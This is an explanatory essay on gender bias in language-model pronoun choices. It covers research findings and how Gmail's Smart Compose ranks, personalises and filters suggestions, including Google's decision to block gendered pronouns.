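In German, the noun for a person usually reveals their gender. A male vet is "der Tierarzt" and a female vet is "die Tierärztin". Mewes, Lauscher and Gautam (2026) built *GRUFF*, a collection of German sentences, to test whether models use this information. The seven models they tested chose the traditional pronouns "er" and "sie" almost perfectly when the noun was the only clue. Adding sentences about other people lowered accuracy sharply. Across all the tests in which an earlier sentence gave the person's pronoun, accuracy averaged 66.5 percent for "er" and 63.2 percent for "sie", a difference that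 was not statistically significant.

Occupational stereotypes were weak in German. When the models overrode the grammar, they did so in ways a simple stereotype would not predict, overusing masculine pronouns for hairdressers and feminine ones for stockbrokers. The pattern for one grammatical case did not reliably hold for another. Mewes and colleagues attribute the weaker bias to German's repeated gender marking. An English speaker who types "investor" leaves the gender open, whereas a German speaker normally has to choose between "Investor" and "Investorin" before reaching any pronoun. The models did worse with the new gender-neutral forms, almost never producing a matching pronoun such as "xier" or "en" when they had only a neutral noun to go on.

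### More women, in much the same order

Results from stories differ from those from forced choices. Chen, Zhan and colleagues had ten models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.2 3B, each write 75 stories for each of 106 occupations. Women typically made up 65 to somewhat over 80 percent of the main characters. They made up at least 80 percent of the characters in 35 occupations, while men reached that share in only five. Lawyers were mostly women, although people rate the occupation as neutral or slightly male.

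The order of the occupations largely hadn't changed, which suggests that the models had not merely stopped using stereotypes. The researchers ranked the occupations by their share of male characters, then compared this ranking with US labour statistics and with people's ratings of how male or female each job seems. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. For GPT-4o, tau was 0.54 with the labour statistics and 0.57 with the ratings. A tau of 0.57 means that the two rankings agree on the order of roughly 78 percent of all pairs of occupations. The ratings were the closer match for all ten models, though often by a small margin.

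Chen, Zhan and colleagues suspected that post-training had caused the shift towards women. They ran the same test on GPT-2 XL, a model from before such training became common, and 82 percent of its main characters were men. This supports their suspicion only weakly, because GPT-2 XL and GPT-4o also differ in size and training text and were released several years apart. A cleaner test is to compare one model at different stages of its training.

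### OLMo 3 at four stages of training

Gadhia and colleagues did this with the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3, whose makers publish a copy of the model after each training stage. The base model has only learned to predict text. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it on about 2.1 million instructions with example answers. The next stage, direct preference optimisation, trains it on pairs of answers, one marked as better than the other. The last stage is reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check.

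The researchers chose 15 occupations, from carpenter to secretary, and described each worker either as having attended university or as not having done so. The prompt left the gender open and asked the model to fill in missing details, "for example: name, gender, ethnicity". For every combination of occupation, education and training stage, they generated 20 narratives at each of four temperatures, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into the choice of words:

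15 occupations × 2 education levels × 4 stages × 4 temperatures × 20 = 9,600 narratives

Another language model read each narrative and labelled the worker male, female or neither. On a second set of 9,600 narratives, whose prompts had stated the worker's gender, it labelled 90.5 percent correctly and assigned the wrong gender in 5.5 percent.

A logistic regression estimated how each factor changed the odds of a female character (the probability of a woman divided by the probability of a man). The odds were 2.31 times the base model's after supervised fine-tuning, 2.77 times after preference optimisation and 3.14 times after reinforcement learning. University education roughly doubled the odds, and higher temperatures lowered them.

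The occupation mattered far more than any of these. With artists as the point of comparison, the odds ratios were:

| Occupation | Odds of a female character, relative to an artist |
|---|---|
| Secretary | 8.21 |
| Nurse | 7.40 |
| Teacher | 2.29 |
| Doctor | 1.10 |
| Gardener | 0.89 |
| Scientist | 0.84 |
| Professor | 0.63 |
| Author | 0.42 |
| Chef | 0.38 |
| Engineer | 0.23 |
| Entrepreneur | 0.19 |
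| Programmer | 0.14 |
| Mechanic | 0.016 |
| Carpenter | 0.006 |

The base model already overrepresented women relative to the US workforce, and each stage of post-training widened the gap. Women were overrepresented in all but the most male-dominated occupations, and carpenters and mechanics remained the least likely to be women.

The evidence for a jump after the base model is stronger than the evidence for a steady climb, because the 95 percent confidence intervals for the three post-trained versions overlap heavily (1.72 to 3.11, 1.65 to 4.65 and 2.14 to 4.62). The base model cannot follow instructions and so received a differently worded prompt, which may have contributed to the jump. The regression also gives each occupation a single odds ratio for all four stages, so the table alone cannot show that the order of the occupations persisted. Checking this requires the separate rates for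 each stage, which Gadhia and colleagues plot against the workforce figures.

The study did not find the cause of the preference in the fine-tuning data. Female words such as "she" and "mother" occurred only 7.7 percent more often there than male ones, and mentions of the 15 occupations were mostly male. Neither statistic explains well why the odds more than doubled. The study leaves open whether the preference came from the developers' choices, the models that helped produce the training data, or something else.

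### How the average can move while the order stays

An odds ratio of 3.14 doesn't mean 3.14 times as many women. Applied to three imaginary occupations, it has this effect:

| Share of women before | Odds before | Odds × 3.14 | Share of women after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 | 0.17 | 14% |
| 50% | 1 | 3.14 | 76% |
| 90% | 9 | 28.3 | 97% |

The average share rises from 48 to 62 percent, and the order of the occupations stays the same. Each occupation's log-odds score has moved towards "she" by log 3.14, or 1.14, so the differences between occupations have not changed. The odds of "she" are still more than a thousand times higher for secretaries than for carpenters.

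Van der Linden and colleagues separate the two effects with a regression. In simplified form, with f standing for the log odds of a woman in an occupation, it reads:

f(model) = α + β × f(workforce)

The researchers subtract the median across occupations from f(workforce), so α shows how far the model departs from the workforce in a typical job. A positive α means the model overrepresents women. The slope β shows how strongly the model stereotypes occupations. The model reproduces the real differences between occupations when β is 1, exaggerates them when β is above 1, and flattens them when β is below 1. A model can therefore have a positive α and a β above 1, overrepresenting women on average while making occupations more segregated than they are.

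They applied this to profiles of workers in 41 US occupations, written by GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium. All four models exaggerated gender differences in a similar way. They tended to repeat one gender within an occupation, so a job in which women are a clear majority could become almost entirely female.

A measure can also capture one effect but not the other. In *When LLMs Imagine People*, Cao, Thomas and Acuna Agost (2026) generated 10,000 fictional people with each of 12 commercial models, the newest being GPT-5. They measured the link between attributes, including gender and occupation, with Cramér's V, which is 0 when two attributes are unrelated and 1 when their association is as strong as possible. If women made up 80 percent of every occupation, V would be 0, because knowing the occupation would not help to guess the gender. Across all the attributes in the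 study, bias did not fall steadily from one model generation to the next, and some biases that had declined returned in later releases. However, the prompt asked for 20 "diverse" profiles at a time, which encourages a model to balance its answers in a way that a request for a single person does not.

### Forced guesses and stated genders

The lean towards women in stories does not extend to every task. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) reports on four models that take both images and text. When asked to guess "male or female" from a picture of a worker whose gender was unclear, the models called hairdressers male 88 to 97 percent of the time and babysitters male 72 to 97 percent of the time. They did not mostly guess female for any occupation with a male majority. For florists, a model could generate reasoning that women typically hold such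 jobs and still answer that the person was male.

The same model can also favor different genders in different tests. GPT-4o mini was among the ten models whose stories featured mostly women. But *An Empirical Investigation of Gender Stereotype Representation in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when Italian prompts paired two roles without stating a gender, both GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash often assigned male pronouns to the manager, the head teacher and the chef, and female ones to the assistant, the teacher and the sous-chef. The order of the roles also influenced the answers. The hierarchy between the two roles may evoke a stereotype that a story about one person does not.

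*Job Unfair* (Casula, Vecellio Salto and colleagues, 2025) tested whether nine open models respected a gender stated in the prompt, as in "they are a kitchen helper and they are", and how they described the person. Because the prompts stated the gender, the study doesn't measure which pronouns models use by default. Two annotators read 4,500 completions in English and Italian. No model misgendered anyone the prompt presented as a man. The models misgendered women and people in gender-neutral prompts in 0.33 percent of the English completions and 36.6 percent of the Italian ones, mostly by referring to them as men.

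The Italian figure is hard to reconcile with Mewes and colleagues' suggestion that gender marking protects against bias in German. The discrepancy may be partly because the Italian prompts included unusual forms, such as "avvocat*" for a lawyer of unspecified gender, and because feminine titles for some occupations are rare in Italian text. The tasks also differed, since the German models had to choose from four pronouns and the Italian ones wrote freely.

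*More Women, Same Stereotypes* and *Job Unfair* are best read together, because counting women and examining how a model writes about them can give different results. In English, 4 percent of completions about women mentioned physical appearance, compared with 1 percent of those about men. Nearly every model used words for warmth and kindness more often for women. Post-training helped in some respects. In several models, it removed "mother" and similar family words from the ten most characteristic words for women.

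Gadhia and colleagues found another such difference in the narratives where they had stated the gender. Every stage of post-training made OLMo 3's stories about men considerably more varied in content. Fine-tuning added less variety to stories about women, which after the two later stages were not significantly more varied than the base model's.

### From a test score to a suggestion in an email

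The log-odds score compares "he" only with "she", but a suggestion must be more probable than every other continuation. The accountant sentence, with probabilities of 0.12 for "he" and 0.04 for "she", scored 1.10. A sentence with probabilities of 0.0003 and 0.0001 would score the same, yet a writer would almost certainly never see either pronoun. Smart Compose also suggests phrases, so "him" can appear at the end of "Did you want to meet him" because the words before it are probable.

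Probability also plays a different role in suggestions than in stories. In *Exposing the Unsaid*, Pelossi, Sevastjanova and colleagues (2026) argue that a single output is a poor basis for an audit because it hides the less likely outputs a model could have produced, and they built a tool that combines hundreds of outputs. This is good advice for studying a model, but Gmail's users see only the more probable phrase, so they would never see a "her" that appears in 40 percent of repeated samples.

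Template tests usually give every occupation the same weight, even though people mention some occupations in email more often than others. Estimating how many people would see a stereotyped pronoun requires knowing how often they write about investors or nurses just before a point where a pronoun is likely. It also requires the rest of the message, including the subject line and any email the user is answering. Mewes and colleagues acknowledge that their templates sacrifice realism for control, and that results from real text may differ.

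These scores apply only to the models that researchers tested, and Smart Compose's model has never been public. As Google described it in 2019, it was a plain text predictor without the kind of post-training that made OLMo 3 write about more women, so the recent shift towards female characters is a poor guide to its default pronouns. A template test of the model also wouldn't show whether the pronoun filter was working, because the filter doesn't change the model's probabilities and the score would be the same with it on or off.

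## How a prediction becomes a suggestion on the screen

Smart Compose uses the model's probabilities to search for likely phrases, scores them and shows at most one. It can therefore suggest "him" every time even when the model gives "him" only a moderately higher probability than "her".

### From keystroke to candidate phrases

In the 2019 system that Chen and colleagues describe, Gmail first checks whether a message is eligible for Smart Compose, then opens a session with a server and sends it a new request at every keystroke. The developers required at least 90% of requests to finish in under 60 milliseconds. They cite a tenth of a second as roughly the longest delay that still feels instantaneous. According to Wu, an early version running on standard processors took hundreds of milliseconds on average. Google reduced this to tens of milliseconds by moving most of the work to TPUs, its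 own chips for machine learning.

To give the model context, the server first looks up the word vectors for the subject line and the previous email, averages them within each field, and attaches the averages to every word it then feeds to the model. The model also receives the date, the time and the user's locale, which help it choose between "Good morning" and "Good evening" or between "behavior" and "behaviour".

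The model then processes the prefix one word at a time, updating its hidden state, a set of numbers that summarises the text so far. Gmail keeps sending a user's requests to the same server, which stores earlier results, so the model usually processes only what the user has typed since the last request.

Next, beam search keeps a list of the m best candidate phrases. At each step, it extends every candidate with each of its k most probable next words, then cuts the list back to the best m. If the user has stopped in the middle of a word, the first step allows only words that fit the letters already typed. A candidate is complete when it reaches sentence punctuation, a special end marker or a maximum length. Developers can also make the search drop unwanted words.

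Keeping several candidates helps because the most probable first word does not always begin the most probable phrase. A word with a probability of 0.5 followed by another of 0.5 gives a phrase probability of 0.25, while a word with a probability of 0.4 followed by one of 0.9 gives 0.36. A program that kept only the top word at each step would miss the more probable phrase.

### The confidence score and the triggering threshold

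The search ranks candidates by a confidence score, which Chen and colleagues define as a length-normalised log conditional probability. They do not print the formula, but the simplest version divides by the number of words:

score(w₁ … wₙ) = (1/n) × Σᵢ log P(wᵢ | context, prefix, w₁ … wᵢ₋₁)

Without the division by the number of words, long phrases would nearly always rank below short ones, because every extra word lowers the phrase's probability. Five words with a probability of 0.8 each have a joint probability of only 0.33, but their score is log 0.8, the same as for a single word with that probability. Taking the exponential of the score turns it back into an average probability per word (a geometric mean), which is easier to read.

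Smart Compose shows the best candidate only if its score reaches the triggering threshold. The developers set this threshold to produce a target coverage, the share of occasions when the system shows a suggestion. When Google extended the feature to Spanish, French, Italian and Portuguese, it gave each language its own threshold to keep coverage similar across them. Chen and colleagues mention no separate threshold for pronouns, although a wrong pronoun may do more harm than a wrong weekday.

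### A four-to-one preference on the screen

The numbers in this example are invented. A user has typed "I am meeting an investor next week. Do you want to meet", and the model gives these probabilities for the next word:

| Next word | Probability |
|---|---|
| him | 0.48 |
| her | 0.12 |
| them | 0.10 |
| there | 0.08 |
| Many other words together | 0.22 |

The threshold is 0.20. There is no pronoun filter, and each suggestion is a single word, leaving out the question mark that would follow.

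"Him" is the most probable word and passes the threshold, so the system shows it. "Her" is less probable and also falls below the threshold. The model gives "him" four times the probability of "her", but beam search involves no randomness, so everyone who typed this text in the same context would see "him".

If the probabilities match what people write, always choosing the likelier pronoun gives the fewest wrong guesses, as in the earlier misgendering calculation. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017) make the general point in *Men Also Like Shopping* that a classifier trained only for accuracy on unbalanced data learns to predict the majority label every time.

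The threshold has even less influence over the pronoun in a longer suggestion. Suppose the system is considering Google's original phrase, "Did you want to meet him", and each of the first five words has a probability of 0.60. With "him" at 0.48, the average per word is 0.58. With "her" at 0.12, it is 0.46, which still easily passes the threshold. Even a pronoun with a probability of 0.001 would lower the average only to 0.21. An unlikely pronoun can therefore pass because the earlier words are likely, and it is then kept off the screen only if a better candidate outranks it.

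### How much the choice of the top candidate adds

The way a program picks words from the same probabilities changes how often each pronoun appears. Counting only "him" and "her" in the invented example:

| Method | "him" | "her" |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling in proportion to the probabilities | 80% | 20% |
| Sampling at a temperature of 0.7 | 88% | 12% |
| Taking only the most probable word | 100% | 0% |

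Thaler and colleagues reported that the sampling method had a small effect, but all four of their settings drew words at random, including one with a temperature of 0.7. Their finding therefore does not apply to a system that shows only the top candidate.

Zhao and colleagues introduced a measure of this kind of change, which subtracts a gender's share in the training data from its share in a model's predictions. They applied it to programs that label images. Women were 66 percent of the people shown cooking in the training images and 84 percent in the predictions, an amplification of 18 percentage points. The average amplification across activities was 5 points. If "him" made up 80 percent of the "him" and "her" continuations in the training emails, the display in the invented example would have an amplification of 20 points.

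Part of such an increase can already be present in the model's probabilities. *Mitigating Gender Bias Amplification in Distribution by Posterior Regularization*, a 2020 paper on the same image-labelling task, counted violations of limits on how far the gender ratios could move from the training data. It found 109 in the probabilities and 173 in the top predictions, so taking the top prediction made an existing problem worse.

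*Decoding and Diversity in Machine Translation* (Roberts, Liang and colleagues, 2020) compared how beam search and random sampling handle pronouns in German-to-English translation. Sampling produced "she" in 35 percent of the places where the human translation had it, and "her" in 33 percent. With beam search, the figures were 4 and 2 percent. Beam search also replaced female pronouns with male ones more often than sampling did, and never replaced male pronouns with female ones.

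Part of that gap comes from the experiment's design. Beam search produces better translations, so to match the two methods in overall quality, the researchers used a model for beam search that had completed only a third of one pass through its training data. A less trained model may rely more on common words whatever the search method. But when Roberts and colleagues used fully trained models, beam search still moved the pronouns towards the more common gender. In translations into German, this increased the share of "sie", which can mean "she", "they" or "you" and is more common than "er" ("he"). Beam search favours the more common pronoun, which in English text is usually the male one.

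Showing only the top candidate amplifies weak preferences the most. It adds one percentage point to the share of "him" if the model favours "him" over "her" by 99 to 1, but 49 points if the model favours "him" by 51 to 49. *To Diverge or Not to Diverge* (2024), a comparison of human and machine translation, reports a similar effect in grammar. Beam search increased the share of a grammatical pattern most when sampling would have produced it about 40 to 50 percent of the time.

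### Three options instead of one

With the invented probabilities, a phone keyboard that shows the three most probable words would offer "him", "her" and "them". The keyboard in *When Stereotypes GTG* works roughly this way, taking the model's three most probable tokens and extending each one until it forms a complete word. A user who wants "her" can tap it, although the model still gives "him" four times the probability of "her".

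A row of three suggestions may not include both "him" and "her". If the model gave "him" a probability of 0.53 and "her" 0.07, with everything else unchanged, the row would show "him", "them" and "there".

A phrase's position in the list may also affect how often people select it. In *The Impact of Multiple Parallel Phrase Suggestions on Email Input*, Buschek, Zürn and Eiband (2021) had 156 people write emails with zero, one, three or six suggestions at a time. When three phrases appeared, people selected 7.3 percent of those in first place, 5.6 percent of those in second and 4.0 percent of those in third. The list was in order of probability, so people may have selected the top phrases more often because those fitted better, because people saw them first, or both.

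More options take longer to read. Study participants needed an average of 2.4 seconds to choose from one suggestion, 4.0 seconds from three and 5.5 seconds from six. This is a good reason to show only one suggestion in a feature meant to save time, though 62 percent of the participants thought three was the right number. Phones don't always show several options either. The iPhone also offers inline predictions, which users can turn on or off.

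### Why the previous email may not correct the guess

Suppose the user is replying to an email that refers to the investor as "she". "Her" is then clearly the better prediction, but the 2019 model had only a crude way of using this information. It represented the previous email by the average of its word vectors:

c = (1/N) × (e₁ + e₂ + … + e_N)

An average does not depend on word order. "She is the investor and he is the lawyer" and "He is the investor and she is the lawyer" contain the same words, so they have the same average. The model would give "him" the same probability after either sentence, although the investor's pronoun is different. Length is another problem, because a single "she" in a 200-word email contributes only 1/200 of the average.

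This is an inference from the model's design, because Chen and colleagues report no test of pronouns in earlier messages. The average still preserves some useful information. Adding the subject and the previous email improved the model's log perplexity from 3.39 to 3.26, and an email that contained "she" ten times and "he" never might well raise the probability of "her". The method is least reliable when an email mentions several people. The model can more easily use a "she" in the user's own draft, because it reads the prefix word by word.

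Google tried models that could make better use of the previous email. One kind treated the task like translation, with the subject line and previous email as the source text, and used an attention mechanism to draw on individual words. Wu writes that this approach worked well but missed the latency limit "by orders of magnitude". Transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, were also slower than the recurrent network that Google chose, and they barely improved the suggestions people would see. The largest Transformer in the comparison matched the user's actual words in 67.73 percent of suggestions, compared with 66.99 percent for a much smaller recurrent network. Chen and colleagues suspected that the better models improved mostly in places where confidence was too low to trigger a suggestion.

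Wu also wrote that Google would deploy more advanced models once they were fast enough, so Smart Compose may now use the previous email better than it did in 2019.

### What a user's own emails can change

Smart Compose also adapts to the individual. Google trains a small personal model on the emails each user has sent in the past few months and combines it with the global model at every step of the beam search:

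P_final = α × P_personal + (1 − α) × P_global

The weight α is the same for every word. The system uses only the global model when α is 0 and only the personal model when α is 1. Chen and colleagues tested 11 values on real user data, and suggestions most often matched what people wrote when α was 0.4. After the launch, the click-through rate rose by about 6 percent in relative terms and exact matches by 10 percent. They checked the weight used in the live system in further tests with users, but do not report its value. According to Google's help page, personalisation is on by default, and users who turn it off see generic suggestions.

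Applied to the invented investor example with α at 0.4, the formula gives "him" a probability of 0.4 × P_personal(him) + 0.6 × 0.48. Four imaginary users, again without a pronoun filter, would get these results:

| Pronoun in the user's own emails | Personal model (him / her / them) | Final probability (him / her / them) | Suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly "him" | 0.70 / 0.05 / 0.05 | 0.57 / 0.09 / 0.08 | him |
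| "Him" and "her" equally | 0.30 / 0.30 / 0.10 | 0.41 / 0.19 / 0.10 | him |
| Mostly "her" | 0.10 / 0.70 / 0.05 | 0.33 / 0.35 / 0.08 | her |
| Mostly "them" | 0.05 / 0.05 / 0.70 | 0.31 / 0.09 / 0.34 | them |

A user's emails can therefore strengthen the default, weaken it or replace it. For the user who writes "him" and "her" equally often, the preference for "him" falls from four to one to about two to one, but the screen still shows "him". "Her" overtakes "him" only if the personal model gives it a probability at least 0.54 higher:

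0.4 × (P_personal(her) − P_personal(him)) > 0.6 × (0.48 − 0.12)

Personal emails also cannot make the system withhold a suggestion here. Even if the personal model gave "him" a probability of zero, the global model would contribute 0.29, which is above the threshold, so the system would still suggest "him" unless another word scored higher.

The personal model is also unlikely to connect "investor" with a pronoun eight words later, because it is an n-gram model, an older kind that relies on counts of short word sequences. When a long sequence is missing from its counts, the model falls back on a shorter one, as Chen, Suresh and colleagues (2019) describe in *Federated Learning of N-gram Language Models*. The personal probabilities would then mainly reflect which pronoun the user tends to write after "to meet", whatever the occupation of the person mentioned.

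Suppose the global model's probabilities for a nurse are the reverse of those for an investor, with "her" at 0.48 and "him" at 0.12. For the user who mostly writes "him", the final probabilities after the nurse sentence are 0.35 for "him" and 0.31 for "her", so the system suggests "him" for both the nurse and the investor. An assistant who has spent months arranging meetings for one female director could see "her" suggested for both.

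## Removing suggestions that contain a gendered pronoun

In the version of Smart Compose that Google released in 2018, the pronoun filter withheld any suggestion that contained "him" or "her", whatever the result of these calculations.

### Google's reasons and the stated cost

Global News' *Google blocks gendered pronouns like 'her' or 'him' from its new AI*, a reprint of Dave's Reuters report, gives the fullest account of the decision. Lambert, the Gmail product manager, said a team of about 15 engineers and designers had tried several workarounds, but none proved bias-free or worthwhile. The team chose the strictest option, which was to make fewer suggestions. Prabhakar Raghavan, who had overseen Gmail's engineering until a recent promotion, said the only reliable technique was "to be conservative".

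Neither Lambert nor Chen and colleagues describe the workarounds. The workarounds may have left some bias in place, made the suggestions worse, or taken too long for a system that has to respond within 60 milliseconds. "Bias-free" is also a demanding standard, since a method that removed nine tenths of the bias would still not meet it. Chen and colleagues state a more modest aim for the filter, writing that Google removed the suggestions "to limit the impact" of the bias and that they were still exploring algorithmic ways to handle it.

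Google already blocked words in its predictive products, including expletives, racial slurs, and mentions of business rivals or tragic events. It had reason to be careful, having apologised in 2015 after its photo service labelled a Black couple as gorillas and altered its search autocomplete in 2016 after an antisemitic suggestion.

Pronouns are an odd addition to such a list. A slur is objectionable in almost any email, but "him" is a problem only when the suggestion gets the person's gender wrong or relies on a stereotype. A filter that matches only the word can't distinguish those cases from harmless ones, so it removes "him" even when the email makes the correct pronoun obvious.

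According to Lambert, the filter removes fewer than 1 percent of the suggestions that Smart Compose would otherwise show. Chen and colleagues reported in 2019 that Smart Compose saved its users over a billion characters of typing a week. If the removed suggestions were as long as the others and people accepted them as often, users would have to type roughly ten million more characters a week at most because of the filter.

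The percentage may seem low given how common "he" and "she" are. One likely reason is that many of the phrases people repeat in emails are about the writer and the recipient, as in "Look forward to seeing you". Another is that a model with little evidence of someone's gender divides its probability between pronouns, so a short suggestion containing one is less likely to reach the triggering threshold.

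Lambert's figure measures how many suggestions were lost, but not how many of the withheld pronouns would have been wrong or how many followed a stereotype. It also dates from before Smart Compose worked in Spanish, French, Italian and Portuguese, and the loss could differ in those languages. Raghavan said that "in each language, the net of inappropriateness has to cover something different".

Google extended the ban to Smart Reply, where it could remove the pronouns from the prepared list of replies. Smart Compose needed a filter that works while the system is running.

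### Two ways to build the filter

A developer can apply the rule after beam search has finished or while it is still building phrases.

In the simpler design, the search runs as usual and the program checks the winning suggestion against a list of gendered pronouns. If the suggestion contains one, the program shows nothing. The other design removes the pronouns from the possible next words at every step of the search. The program may then show a phrase that would otherwise have ranked below one containing "him".

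In the invented investor example, the model gave "him" a probability of 0.48 after "Do you want to meet", compared with 0.12 for "her", 0.10 for "them" and 0.08 for "there". The threshold was 0.20. If the program filters only finished suggestions, it discards "him", the top suggestion, and shows nothing.

If the program drops "him" and "her" during the search, the remaining words have a combined probability of only 0.40. The developer can leave their probabilities as they are or rescale them to add up to one. With B standing for the total probability of the dropped words, the rescaled probability of any other word w is:

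P′(w) = P(w) / (1 − B)

For "them", this gives 0.10 / (1 − 0.60) = 0.25, which is above the threshold.

| Design | Best remaining candidate | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | "him", 0.48 | him |
| Discard the winning suggestion if it contains a pronoun | None | Nothing |
| Drop pronouns during the search, without rescaling | "them", 0.10 | Nothing |
| Drop pronouns during the search and rescale | "them", 0.25 | them |

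Whether the program rescales the remaining words' probabilities can depend on when it removes the pronouns. If it removes them before converting the model's raw scores into probabilities, the probabilities of the remaining words automatically add up to one. Otherwise, those words keep their original probabilities unless the developer adds a step to rescale them.

Rescaling makes the threshold less strict. The model assigns "them" a probability of only 0.1, but after rescaling the program scores it as 0.25. The effect grows with the probability of the dropped words. If "him" and "her" together had a probability of 0.95, every other probability would rise twentyfold, and a word with an original probability of 0.01 would reach the threshold.

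In longer suggestions, "them" can appear even without rescaling. In the earlier calculation for "Did you want to meet him", each of the first five words had a probability of 0.60. If "them" replaces "him" with its original probability of 0.10, the average per word is 0.45, far above the threshold. A program that dropped gendered pronouns during the search would probably suggest "Did you want to meet them", while one that discarded finished suggestions containing them would again show nothing.

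If a developer filters suggestions only after the search finishes, the program may have no usable candidate to fall back on. Suppose the search keeps only two candidates at each step. After "Do you want to meet", it keeps "him" and "her" and drops "them", so removing the gendered pronouns at the end leaves an empty list. Filtering during the search would have let it keep "them" and "there" instead.

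Google's public descriptions don't make clear which design it used. Chen and colleagues write that the search can drop words that are "offensive or otherwise undesirable for product reasons", so the system could have handled pronouns that way. But elsewhere in the paper they describe the pronoun rule as removing "any suggestions with a gender pronoun", which sounds more like discarding whole phrases. The decision to limit coverage also fits discarding whole phrases slightly better, because a search that avoids pronouns will often find something else to suggest.

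The choice affects users, because some do not see "them" as a neutral replacement for a gendered pronoun. *"One-Size-Fits-All"?* (Lucy, Blodgett and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies in which 491 people in the United States judged possible replies to short messages, some of which mentioned a person called Kalen. One participant rejected the reply "Yes, I'll thank them" because it did "not sound like proper grammar". Another was shown "I'm so happy for him!" as a reply to the news of Kalen's promotion and changed "him" to "them".

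### Why showing nothing can beat correcting the guess

Google's team could have kept suggesting pronouns and tried to correct the model's preference for "him" after "investor". This could have made matters worse, for reasons that appear when the earlier misgendering calculation is split by gender.

Suppose that 80 percent of the investors people mention in their emails are men and 20 percent are women. Suppose also that every man uses "he", every woman uses "she", and the text contains no clue to an individual investor's gender. The misgendering rates are then:

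| What the system suggests | Men misgendered | Women misgendered | All investors misgendered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "him" | 0% | 100% | 20% |
| "Him" or "her" with equal chance | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| "Him" 80% of the time, at random | 20% | 80% | 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% |
| No pronoun | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Always suggesting the more likely pronoun, "him", again produces the fewest errors, but all of them misgender women. Choosing pronouns in proportion to the actual shares of men and women misgenders more people overall and still gets the pronoun wrong for four in five women.

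Changing the model's probabilities can change how the system guesses, but it can't bring the error rate to zero, because the email doesn't indicate this particular investor's gender.

A correction might not change what users see, since beam search would still pick "him" every time as long as "him" scored slightly higher. To produce the even split in the table, Google would also have had to randomize which pronoun it displayed.

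Showing nothing has a price, since always suggesting "him" would be right for 80 percent of investors. Whether the price is worth paying depends on how much harm a wrong pronoun does compared with the benefit of a correct one. If p is the chance that the pronoun is right, g the benefit when it is right and c the harm when it is wrong, suggesting it does more good than harm only when:

p × g > (1 − p) × c, or c/g < p/(1 − p)

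With p at 0.8, the system should withhold "him" if a wrong one does more than four times as much harm as a correct one does good. A correct "him" at the end of a sentence saves the writer two or three keystrokes, so the harm plausibly exceeds that limit. "Not all 'screw ups' are equal," Lambert told Reuters. The case for withholding is weaker when the pronoun ends a long suggestion, because the writer then loses the whole phrase.

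A milder rule based on the same formula would show a pronoun only when the model is very confident. If a wrong pronoun did 99 times as much harm as a correct one did good, p would have to exceed 0.99. This rule would keep "her" after a sentence about someone's sister, but it would also keep pronouns for the occupations with the strongest stereotypes, where a model is most confident. It would work only if the model's confidence were reliable, whereas a complete ban doesn't depend on that confidence.

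The calculation assumes that everyone uses "he" or "she". For an investor who uses "they", both "him" and "her" are wrong, so all three ways of guessing misgender that person every time. Dropping the assumption strengthens the argument for withholding both pronouns.

The zero in the last row refers only to the system's suggestions. A writer who assumes that investors are men can still type "him" about a woman. Lai, the psychologist, told Mashable that the rule "leaves it up to the user to make up their own minds", which he saw as one way for a company to remain neutral.

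There is some evidence that people object to such guesses. Robertson, Olteanu and colleagues (2021) interviewed people about email reply suggestions for *I Can't Reply with That*, and one of the problems they found was replies that assumed someone's gender. When Lucy and colleagues asked about names, 39.3 percent of participants thought that a system should never infer gender from a name. An occupation usually reveals less about gender than a name does, so these participants would presumably object to "him" for an investor too.

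In a separate part of the research, however, participants judging ready-made replies preferred the stereotypical pronouns for Michael and Jennifer in 41.1 percent of cases. People writing their own emails might react differently.

Participants also disagreed about whether the system fails when it suggests nothing. Some preferred no suggestion to one they couldn't use. For example, when participants in the names study found a reply unusable because it wrongly assumed that the writer was somebody's parent, they wanted the system to block it in 80.7 percent of cases. One participant proposed a menu from which the writer could choose "him", "her" or "them". This would let the writer, who knows which pronoun is right, select it, but opening the menu might take longer than typing the word.

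### Ready-made replies at LinkedIn and Microsoft

LinkedIn, Microsoft's professional network, told Reuters in 2018 that it also avoided gendered pronouns in its Smart Replies "to ward off potential blunders". Smart Replies suggest short answers to members' messages.

Removing gendered pronouns would have been easier for LinkedIn than for Google's Smart Compose team. According to InfoQ's *Smart Replies for Member Messages at LinkedIn* (2017), LinkedIn's engineers built a fixed inventory of replies from anonymised conversations and trained a model to choose among them, rather than write replies word by word. They listed a lower risk of inappropriate replies as one of the advantages. InfoQ does not mention pronouns, but LinkedIn could avoid gendered ones by leaving replies that contained them out of the inventory.

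The design also means that users lose less when a reply is removed. LinkedIn grouped replies with the same meaning, such as "yes", "yup" and "yeah", so that the system would offer only one from each group. If a group contained both "I'll let him know" and "I'll pass that on", LinkedIn could delete the first and the system could still offer the second. Smart Compose has no prepared set of equivalents to offer instead.

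LinkedIn also replaced details such as names with placeholders, including one for the recipient's first name. This lets a reply address the recipient personally without a pronoun. It wouldn't help with the investor sentence, because the investor is a third person rather than the recipient.

Microsoft's undated post *Assistive AI Makes Replying Easier* describes a similar method for the company's email and chat replies. The system matches each incoming message with responses from a fixed list. To build the list, Microsoft starts with hundreds of millions of real replies and keeps only short, popular ones that contain no personally identifiable information. It narrows these further with differential privacy, a technique that limits how much any one person's data can affect the result. People then review the remaining responses to make sure each is "generic, grammatical and fair", which Microsoft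 defines as containing nothing offensive, inappropriate or biased.

Microsoft doesn't say whether its reviewers remove replies that contain gendered pronouns. "I'll ask him" contains nothing offensive, and it becomes biased only if the system suggests it after a message about an investor whose gender isn't stated. A reviewer who sees the reply by itself can't know when the system will suggest it. The requirement that replies be generic might exclude it anyway, since it fits only messages about a man.

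The review matters more in chat than in email. Microsoft lets users edit a suggested email reply before they send it, but in chat one tap sends the reply immediately, so a writer who overlooked a wrong pronoun would have no chance to correct it first.

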